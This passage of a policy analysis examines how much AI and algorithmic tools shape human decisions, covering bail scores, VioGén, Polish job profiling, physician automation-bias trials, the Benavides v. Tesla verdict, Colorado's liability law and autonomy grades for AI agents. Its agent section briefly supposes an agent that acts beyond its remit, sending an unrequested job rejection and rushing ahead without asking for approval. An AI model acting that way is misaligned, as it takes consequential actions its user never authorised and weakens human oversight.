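Accuracy is harder to measure than influence, because a court never finds out how someone who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment avoids much of it, because the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If more of these people got signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must have got cash bail unnecessarily.

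In Imai and colleagues' data, 52.4% of people in the group without the score got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% in the group with it. Unnecessary cash bail was therefore about 0.7 points lower with the score. The share of people who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime was also lower with the score, at 21.3% compared with 22.4%. Together, these differences amount to just under two fewer mistakes per 100 cases, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

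Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more careful version of this method and found no significant improvement for new crimes, new violent crimes or missed court dates. They also estimated that if the court had followed the PSA every time, its decisions would have been less accurate than the commissioners' own and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. Replacing the commissioner with a large language model would also have made decisions less accurate.

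In the full trial, new crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and the number of days people spent in jail before trial didn't change measurably either. Griffin and colleagues suggest this is likely because the PSA didn't distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, and because bail itself did little to deter misconduct. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of people.

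The tool's causal share therefore depends on which outcome a regulator considers. The PSA changed who had to find money for bail, but did not noticeably change how long people stayed in jail. A regulator who cared only about jail time might put the tool in a low tier, but one who cared about poor families borrowing $500 for bail might not.

### High agreement in Spain and Poland

In Spain, when a woman reports domestic violence, a police officer asks her a series of questions and enters the answers into a system called VioGén, which rates her risk on a scale from none to extreme. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that the officer then chooses from the protection measures for that level. At the lowest levels officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

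Officers can raise the rating by hand. According to AlgorithmWatch, a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), repeats the figure from earlier research. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. Officials also put the figure at about 95% in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but it isn't clear whether the officials had measured the rate again or were quoting the 2014 study.

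The article also reports a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated the risk to 55 of the women as negligible or low. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

Poland's job centres used a similar arrangement from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored every answer from 0 to 8. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers. The total score put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile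 II and 33% in profile III. The software officially only supported the caseworker's decision, but the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. The government withdrew the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that it violated data protection standards on procedural grounds.

Nobody can tell from an agreement rate whether the software made nearly all of these decisions. Dane County's commissioners matched 70% of recommendations they hadn't seen, and Spanish officers might match 60% or 90% of hidden VioGén ratings. At 60%, the software changes at least a third of the ratings, while at 90% it may change only about one in 20.

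Rules about overrides also affect the figures. If Spanish officers can only raise a rating, an officer who thinks it is too high cannot record that disagreement. In Poland, a caseworker might have left a wrong profile in place because changing it was too much trouble, not because the software was persuasive. The result for the unemployed person is the same, but the remedies differ. Simpler paperwork could help if the caseworker was put off by the effort, but would do little if the caseworker was persuaded by the software.

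In both countries, staff also influenced the result before the software calculated it. An officer worried about a woman could record an ambiguous answer as a "yes" and then accept the resulting high rating. The log would show the officer agreeing with the software, even though the officer's judgement had determined the rating.

The killings don't settle the matter either. Suppose the software rates 80% of all women as negligible or low risk. If the ratings were worthless, those women would make up about 80% of the victims. They made up 55 out of 98, or 56%, so the ratings would carry some information. Some women probably died because a rating was too low, but this count can't show how many, or how many of them an officer working without the software would have protected.

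### Giving physicians wrong advice on purpose

A direct way to measure pass-through is to give people advice known to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of them could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

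This is almost the same as the rough test for causal share. The physicians with error-free advice got the main diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, and the others 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

That gap is an average over all six cases, but only three had errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the gap in the three with errors was twice as large, about 37 points (29 without the adjustment). So roughly one wrong recommendation in three led to a wrong diagnosis that correct advice would have prevented. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* adds that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the wrong advice affected only them, it misled them 40% to 50% of the time.

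A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), used a tool that made its own mistakes. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw the answer and citations from CORA, a language model system, and decided whether to change their answer. The study had no control group without CORA, but each physician's first answer serves as a comparison. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

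Based on the study's counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physician's first answer was right in 48 of those, but the physician abandoned it in 17 of the 48. In the other 44 decisions, the physician was already wrong and stayed wrong. The final answer was therefore wrong in 61 of the 92 cases (66%), but only 17 of those errors (18% of the 92) arose after the physician saw the advice.

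Both percentages are useful to a regulator. The 66% shows that physicians were a weak check on CORA's errors, partly because CORA tended to fail on questions that they also found hard. The 18% is a better estimate of the damage CORA did. CORA also corrected far more answers than it spoiled, so a high pass-through doesn't by itself show that people would be better off without a tool.

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the better-supported errors may simply have been more plausible. Even so, a rule requiring an AI system to cite its sources could increase pass-through for some of its worst mistakes.

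The effect can also be much smaller. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist adopted its error.

| Who received the advice | Compared with | Extra errors per 100 wrong outputs |
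|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Correct advice on other mammograms | 60 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | The same | 57 |
| Very experienced radiologists | The same | 37 |
| Physicians in Pakistan | Correct advice on the same cases | 29 to 37 |
| Physicians in dermatology (Chanda and colleagues) | Their own first answers | 18 |
| Lung pathologists | Reading without the model | About 10 |

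The rows aren't strictly comparable. Where the comparison is with correct advice, the figure includes the benefit that correct advice would have brought, which makes it larger. The mammogram figures may also be high because that experiment first built up the readers' trust. But a sixfold range is too wide to attribute confidently to these differences, and in every row the system only advised and a qualified person decided.

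### The same declared role, with different shares

The PSA changed about 6 decisions in 100, while CORA's advice changed at least 133 of 736 answers, or 18 in 100. A scheme based only on declared roles would treat these two systems and VioGén alike, because the declared role of all three is to recommend.

A single tool's causal share can vary from case to case. The PSA had more influence on decisions about people who scored 5 than on decisions about the average defendant. The share also depends on who uses the tool. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists with more experience relied less on an AI system, which protected them from bad advice but may also have led them to ignore good advice. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies in which the effects of experience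 were inconsistent, so a regulator can't assume that senior staff are a safeguard.

Workload probably also affects how much a system determines decisions. According to text from Eticas in the AI Incident Database, Spanish officers raise VioGén's rating less often when they feel overworked. A tier based on a trial in a quiet month could therefore be too low for a busy one.

It is less clear how a tool's influence changes as people get used to it. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model rarely makes errors. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which automated recommendations influenced sentencing less over time. The review found that judges often overrule risk tools, and that the tools have very modest effects at most. Perhaps judges lose respect for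 a tool they think is often wrong, while doctors stop checking one that is nearly always right. Because a tool's influence may rise or fall over time, a regulator would have to repeat the measurement.

### What a regulator could require

The least intrusive option is to make people record their own judgement before they see the output. The record shows how often they switch and, once the right answer is known, whether switching helped. Recording a judgement first may also reduce deference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. The tool can still help when people see its output second, since *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which AI improved diagnosis as both a first and a second opinion.

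The main drawback of recording unaided judgements is the time it takes. If each takes 10 minutes, recording them for 5,000 cases takes more than 800 hours, while a random sample of 200 takes about 33. People who know they will see the tool's answer may also put little effort into their first judgement, and would then seem to depend on the tool more than they do. Recording isn't a complete safeguard, although Colorado's Standard 1 would have accepted such a record as evidence of independence. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and still dropped a correct answer for a wrong one in 35% of the cases where they could have.

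Periodically withholding a tool's advice, as in Dane County, gives a cleaner measure of its influence because nobody has to do anything unusual in the cases where the advice is hidden. Withholding is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps. Once there is good evidence that it does, withholding it means giving some people worse decisions to measure its influence, which would be hard to justify for a system that detects strokes.

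Withholding the score also requires many cases. Dane County withheld it in half of the 1,891 cases, which gave a standard error of 2 points. A court that withheld it in one case in 20 would need about 11,000 cases, 550 of them without the score, for the same precision. A small town's court might take decades to hear that many, so regulators would probably have to pool results from many courts, even though the tool's influence may differ between them.

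Courts also have to agree to take part. Harvard Law School's *Judging from Empirical Research* uses the Dane County trial to discuss whose agreement a study needs. Defendants are the hardest to ask, since someone in jail is badly placed to refuse. Officials may also act before the results are in. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county planned to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. That was four years before Griffin and colleagues reported that it had no benefit.

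A regulator could require planted errors to find out what happens when a tool is wrong, which withholding the tool's advice can't show. If the true pass-through is about 30%, measuring it to within 10 points takes roughly 80 planted errors. Waiting for natural errors takes much longer, because a system that is wrong in 2% of cases would need 4,000 cases to produce 80 errors, and somebody would have to know the right answer in all 4,000.

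Planted errors can hurt people unless someone corrects every affected decision in time, which is easier with a bank's letters than with urgent decisions. A police officer who has told a frightened woman that she is at low risk can't easily correct that advice, and an emergency doctor may have to act within minutes. In those settings, mixing closed cases with known outcomes into training sessions would be safer, although staff may check more carefully when they know it is an exercise.

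Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Staff who know that some outputs are fake may check all of them more carefully, which is welcome, or start rejecting good advice. An employer that wanted a low figure could also plant absurd mistakes, such as an applicant aged 212, and report that its staff had caught every one. The regulator would do better to choose the errors itself, from mistakes the system has made.

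## Benavides v. Tesla: dividing fault between a driver and a software maker

The Dane County trial estimated a tool's influence by comparing hundreds of bail hearings. A jury can divide responsibility for a single event, even though nobody can rerun it with the software switched off. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which made the Autopilot software he was using.

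### How comparative fault works

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility for a harm, and the damages are divided in the same proportions. If a cyclist loses $100,000 in an accident that was 20% her own fault, she recovers $80,000. Most states once followed an older rule, contributory negligence, under which she would have recovered nothing because it barred claims by anyone even 1% at fault. *Dividing Responsibility* (Votruba, 2020) traces that rule to an English case of 1809. By 2019, only four states and Washington, D.C., still used it.

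The other states differ over how much fault a plaintiff can bear and still recover something:

- Under the pure rule, there is no limit. A cyclist who was 90% at fault would recover $10,000. Votruba counted 12 states with this rule.
- Under the 50% bar, she recovers nothing if her fault is 50% or more. Ten states used it.
- Under the 51% bar, she recovers nothing if her fault is more than half. This was the most common rule, with 23 states.

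(South Dakota has a rule of its own, which compares "slight" with "gross" negligence.)

Florida used the pure rule at the time of the crash and moved to the 51% bar for most negligence cases in 2023. Neither bar would have affected the victims in the Tesla case, because the jury put no fault on them. But if the driver had been hurt and had sued Tesla, with 67% of the fault he would have recovered a third of his damages under the pure rule and nothing under either bar.

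The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* is a statement of legal principles that American courts often consult. Section 8 of its volume on dividing liability lists two factors for a jury to consider when choosing the percentages. The first, which is about blame, is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they knew about the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second, which is close to causal share, is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. Section 8 gives no weights for combining them.

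People divide responsibility very differently when they have no formula. Votruba asked 210 people to assign shares of it for a crash in which a driver named Rick speeds down a wet, foggy road and hits a city bus that has run out of gas and is partly blocking the way. They could assign shares to Rick, the bus, the conditions, luck and anything else. Those who considered Rick negligent gave him 63% on average, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The average of eight such people's independent answers would still typically vary by about 9 points from one group to the next. Real jurors hear far more evidence and discuss it, so they may vary less. In the Tesla case, a 9-point difference in fault equaled about $12 million in compensatory damages.

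People also like round numbers, and about 16% of those participants gave Rick exactly 50%. This habit makes the one-point difference between the 50% and 51% bars matter more than it seems to, because the two rules differ only when the jury splits the fault evenly. In that case, the cyclist gets nothing under the 50% bar and $50,000 under the 51% bar.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. The pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what happened. Autopilot was controlling the car's speed and steering, and limited it to 45 mph on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph, which suspended that limit but left the automatic steering on. About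 a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake.

He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't sound an alarm or apply the emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before the collision, or about 150 feet at 62 mph. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

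McGee told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that Autopilot didn't stop for signs and that driving safely was his job. But he testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

Autopilot gave inattentive drivers repeated warnings, then a "strikeout" that took away their use of the system. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout, he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on this drive.

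### What each side argued

The victims' side argued that Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features they said the car should have had:

- a geographical limit that would have kept drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
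- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The owner's manual said the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but Tesla let drivers activate it on two-lane country roads. The US road safety regulator later found that Autopilot's extensive control of the car encouraged drivers to trust it, while its checks on their attention were weak. The regulator also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", although there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

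Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It also said Autopilot met or exceeded industry standards. The Chamber of Commerce added that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may then hit it.

The two sides were partly comparing the crash with different alternatives. Tesla's case is stronger if the alternative is a car without Autopilot. An expert for the victims conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone anyway, and that other drivers run that stop sign without Autopilot. The victims' case is stronger if the alternative is the same car with a better Autopilot. According to the manual, the collision warning could monitor up to 525 feet ahead, which takes almost six seconds to cover at 62 mph. An alarm at that distance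 might have made McGee look up in time. Another of the victims' experts thought the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended him from using Autopilot that day.

The second comparison is closer to the rough test for causal share. It also resembles one of Florida's two tests for a defective design, the one based on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

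Tesla had hoped to avoid a trial, but Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's admission of unsafe driving didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

### From 33% to $243 million

The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share is $42.6 million, of which $23.1 million is for Angulo and, according to Carrier Management (2026), $19.5 million is for Benavides' estate. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

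McGee's 67% share of the fault comes to about $86 million, but he wasn't a defendant, so the verdict didn't require him to pay it. Each percentage point of fault that a jury assigns to a driver who isn't a defendant reduces what the victims receive, unless they can recover the money from him separately.

Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensatory damages. It also cites a pre-trial agreement that it says has the same effect (Electrek, 2026). Each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla adds about $1.3 million to the compensatory damages it owes. Under the cap, the jury's percentage would matter far more, because each point would also raise the limit on punitive damages by about $3.9 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of its share of the compensatory damages, and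 that total compensatory damages should be at most $69 million.

| If the courts decide that | Tesla's compensatory share | Punitive damages | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages can be three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170 million |
| Punitive damages can only equal Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85 million |
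| The same limit applies and compensation falls to $69 million | $23 million | $23 million | $46 million |
| No punitive damages are allowed | $42.6 million | $0 | $43 million |

In February 2026, Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. No decision has been reported since.

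The punitive damages look like the weakest part of the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, points out that the jury considered only strict liability claims, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and the foundation says the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025) reports that a Florida appeals court recently rejected punitive claims over another 2019 crash, because the driver's widow hadn't shown that Tesla probably knew its software would cause death or serious injury.

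The 33% is an odd kind of "fault", because the jury could have found the design defective without deciding that anyone at Tesla had behaved badly.

### Was McGee a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the system and its maker. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them in bad conditions.

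Tesla made drivers responsible for constantly supervising Autopilot while selling a product that made supervision feel unnecessary. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla has defended itself in Autopilot lawsuits by blaming the driver. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. Benavides was the first such case in which the victim was a third party, and it is probably harder to tell a bystander's family that the driver should have been more careful.

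The verdict fits the description of a moral crumple zone less well. McGee had a good deal of control. His foot was on the accelerator, he could have looked up at any time, and he said that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He also didn't take all the blame, and Tesla owes the victims far more than it would have paid to settle. A clearer moral crumple zone would be a driver who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel when the software suddenly steers towards a barrier, leaving one second to react. If a jury assigned 67% of the fault to that driver, it would be misplacing most of the blame.

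Elish's argument applies better to the three months before the crash. Tesla's systems recorded McGee's misuse of Autopilot, but the company didn't give him more training or significantly restrict his access. It relied on him to correct his own inattention. Under the military's control categories, an inattentive driver would be a doubtful safeguard, regardless of the duties the manual assigned him.

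### Why a fault percentage can't set a risk tier

Tesla's 33% depends on how much the jury blamed McGee, so it doesn't measure Autopilot's causal share. If McGee had lost consciousness from a heart attack instead of reaching for his phone, with his foot still on the accelerator, the car would have behaved the same way and the same people would have been hurt. A jury would probably have assigned him little or no fault, because he had done nothing wrong. If it still found the design defective, Tesla's percentage would have been much higher, even though the software had played the same part.

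A maker's percentage can also fall while its system's causal share stays the same. If Tesla had added ten more warnings and McGee had ignored them all, a jury might have been more sympathetic to Tesla. A risk tier based on fault would reward makers for adding warnings that don't work. (Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this problem by separating responsibility from blame.)

Fault percentages also apply to parties rather than systems. Tesla's 33% covers its design choices and its warnings, and another company selling identical software with more modest advertising might get a lower percentage. Juries see only cases in which something went wrong. If a system prevents 1,000 crashes and contributes to ten, only those ten could reach a court.

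A regulator could still use the Restatement's two factors if it considered them separately. The strength of the causal connection would help set the oversight tier. The maker's conduct, such as what it did after recording 23 strikeouts, would be relevant to penalties and to how far the regulator should trust its account of the system.

A regulator could also borrow the practice of judging without a formula. Suppose five assessors read the same file on a tool that recommends benefit decisions. The file contains override records, the results of tests with planted errors, and interviews with caseworkers. Each assessor rates the tool's causal share as low, medium or high before discussing it with the others. They could consider evidence that no formula accounts for, such as a caseworker's remark that her manager questions every override.

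Votruba's results suggest using broad ratings like these rather than exact percentages. If the assessors did use percentages, a threshold of 45% or 55% would be safer than 50%, because fewer people would choose that exact number. Unlike a jury, a regulator could also order an experiment before setting the tier if the assessors disagreed widely.

Assessors would need access to the maker's data, and this case shows why they can't just rely on the maker to provide it. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' side didn't exist. Two months earlier, Tesla had said in its motion that the court had rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. In a lawsuit over a death, the victims' lawyers have the motive and the legal power to pursue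 missing data, but nobody has the same motive when a regulator assigns a tier before anyone has been hurt.

### How Colorado divides liability

Colorado's SB 26-189 keeps influence and fault apart, at least for one kind of lawsuit. Its liability rules cover claims that a decision about someone, such as a refusal to hire them, broke state discrimination law. Under the text passed by the Colorado General Assembly, the company that developed an AI tool is liable only to the extent that two conditions are met:

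- The tool materially influenced the decision, under the test described earlier.
- The organisation using the tool did so in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for".

If both conditions are met, the court divides fault between the developer and the organisation "based on their relative fault". The law sets no percentages and lists no factors, so a court might well use factors like those in the Restatement.

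Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool as its manual recommends, the tool unlawfully ranks older applicants lower, and the employer notices the pattern but does nothing. If a court awarded $200,000 and assigned 60% of the fault to the developer, the developer's share would be $120,000 and the employer's $80,000. If the employer had instead ranked applicants using the output of a tool sold only for scheduling interviews, the developer would owe nothing under this law, even if the output had determined every decision. The tool's influence is a condition for the developer's liability, but it doesn't set the amount.

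The law's words "marketed" and "advertised" limit how far a company can rely on disclaimers, much as the EU's approach to intended purpose does. The law doesn't cover cars, but under a similar rule Tesla couldn't have relied on the manual's restriction to highways if its advertising had shown Autopilot on country roads.

Colorado also limits how the two companies can divide liability by contract. A large developer might otherwise require every small employer to cover the cost of any discrimination claim, including claims caused by the developer's own mistakes. The law voids such clauses, whichever company they protect. It makes an exception for a developer that met its duty to document the tool, if the customer used the tool in a way the developer never intended. Both companies can still buy insurance.

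The law hasn't taken effect yet, so no court has divided fault under these rules. When one does, it should have some records, because organisations must keep compliance records for at least three years. Those may include which version of the tool was in use. But the law doesn't require an employer to find out what its managers would have decided without the tool, so a court may have to divide fault without knowing that.

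## AI agents: grading systems that act without waiting for a decision

Courts and regulators can usually identify the decision that a credit score or bail recommendation affects. This is much harder with an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions such as searching websites, running programs or sending emails.

Suppose a café owner tells an agent to cut the café's energy bill. The agent reads old bills, compares 30 tariffs, picks one, signs up and cancels the old contract, making dozens of choices from one instruction. The rough test for causal share is hard to apply here, because each output affects the next. If the agent misreads the first bill, it will compare the wrong tariffs and may sign a different contract.

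Severity also changes during a task. Comparing tariffs is harmless, while cancelling a contract too early could be expensive. The domain can change too, for example from office administration to hiring, when an agent told to tidy a manager's inbox finds a job application and sends a rejection.

Small error rates add up too. If an agent takes 40 actions and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it completes the task without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.99^40). A person who checked every action and caught four of every five errors would raise this to about 92%, but making 40 checks per task would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

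### Five levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the user's role in the whole task, so they do not have to identify a single decision. They define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
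| 1. Operator | Helps when asked, and may suggest actions | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan or takes over the agent's part at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work, and asks for advice and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the agent or requests changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approves or rejects what the agent brings to them |
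| 5. Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log or switches the agent off |

The paper illustrates the levels with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the user searches for sources and the agent summarises them on request. At level 4, the agent chooses the sources and data itself but asks for a password if it needs one. At level 5, it works around any obstacle and delivers a finished report.

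The model and its tools are the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capabilities and from its "agency", which depends partly on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator might run all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy but little agency. Other scales combine these properties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares such scales, including one whose lowest level is a system that performs a single automated task. The calculator agent would be at the bottom of that scale and at the top of Feng and colleagues'.

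Level 4 depends heavily on the agent's judgement, because the agent has to recognise that an action is consequential before it can ask for approval. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how to keep approvers from agreeing to requests without scrutinising them. They also note that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only one easy approval. A "user" can also be another AI agent, so an agent with an approver may have no human approver.

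### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, issue certificates stating the maximum level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that it operates at the stated level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. A certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, so a developer who gave the agent a new tool for changing a database would have to renew the certificate.

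The scheme accounts for possible harm only indirectly. Feng and colleagues suggest that level 5 may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. An autonomy case shows how the agent behaves, not whether that behaviour is safe, so somebody else still has to decide whether level 4 is acceptable for an agent with access to medical records. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

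The proposed test for an agent's level partly measures how much help the agent needs, which is a matter of capability, so it could give a clumsy, reckless agent a reassuringly low level. The evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it level 5 if it reaches a target success rate. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent reaches the target. If the target is 80% of tasks, an agent that completes 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice is rated level 3. But it may have failed 40% of tasks when working alone because it rushed ahead without asking anyone.

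### Singapore's factors

Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. MDDI's official announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance on deploying agents responsibly. *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists the framework's four parts: assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly. The government updated the framework in May, according to Digital Policy Alert.

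The framework assesses an agent on factors including what it can access, whether its actions can be reversed and how autonomous it is. Access and reversibility mostly concern how much harm the agent could do, while autonomy is closer to causal share. An agent that reads a hotel's bookings and answers questions about them would do well on all three, even if nobody checks its answers. If the hotel also lets it cancel bookings and issue refunds, its autonomy stays the same but it could do more harm.

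Reversibility also affects how many errors get through. If someone can undo an action, checking afterwards can replace approval beforehand. But the chance to undo it may not last. For example, a hotel can restore a cancelled booking only until another guest takes the last room. Someone also has to notice the mistake in time, so an agent whose actions are reversible in principle may still need good monitoring.

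Singapore's approach lets an organisation lower the risk by changing what it deploys. The hotel, for example, could remove the agent's access to refunds. The EU AI Act, by contrast, keeps a hiring system in the same tier however carefully recruiters review its output. But Singapore's framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The assessment therefore doesn't place an agent in a legal tier, and a hotel that wants automatic refunds can persuade itself that they are easy to reverse.

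### How closely people supervise agents

Both schemes depend on people supervising an agent roughly as planned. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it asks for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's other services.

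Users can turn the permission requests off. The Decoder reports that new users turned them off completely in about 20% of sessions. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives a figure of over 40% for people who had used the agent about 750 times. The same software therefore moved from approval towards observation without any change by its developer. A certificate could still state the highest level the settings allow, but a regulator couldn't learn from it how people usually use the agent.

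The rise doesn't necessarily mean that individual users became more trusting. According to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been unusually willing to automate from the start. Some may also have trusted the agent all along and only later changed the default setting.

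Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to a summary on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which can be a sensible way to supervise. Or they may have given the agent harder tasks, which went wrong more often. The typical turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, which is longer than most people will watch a screen attentively.

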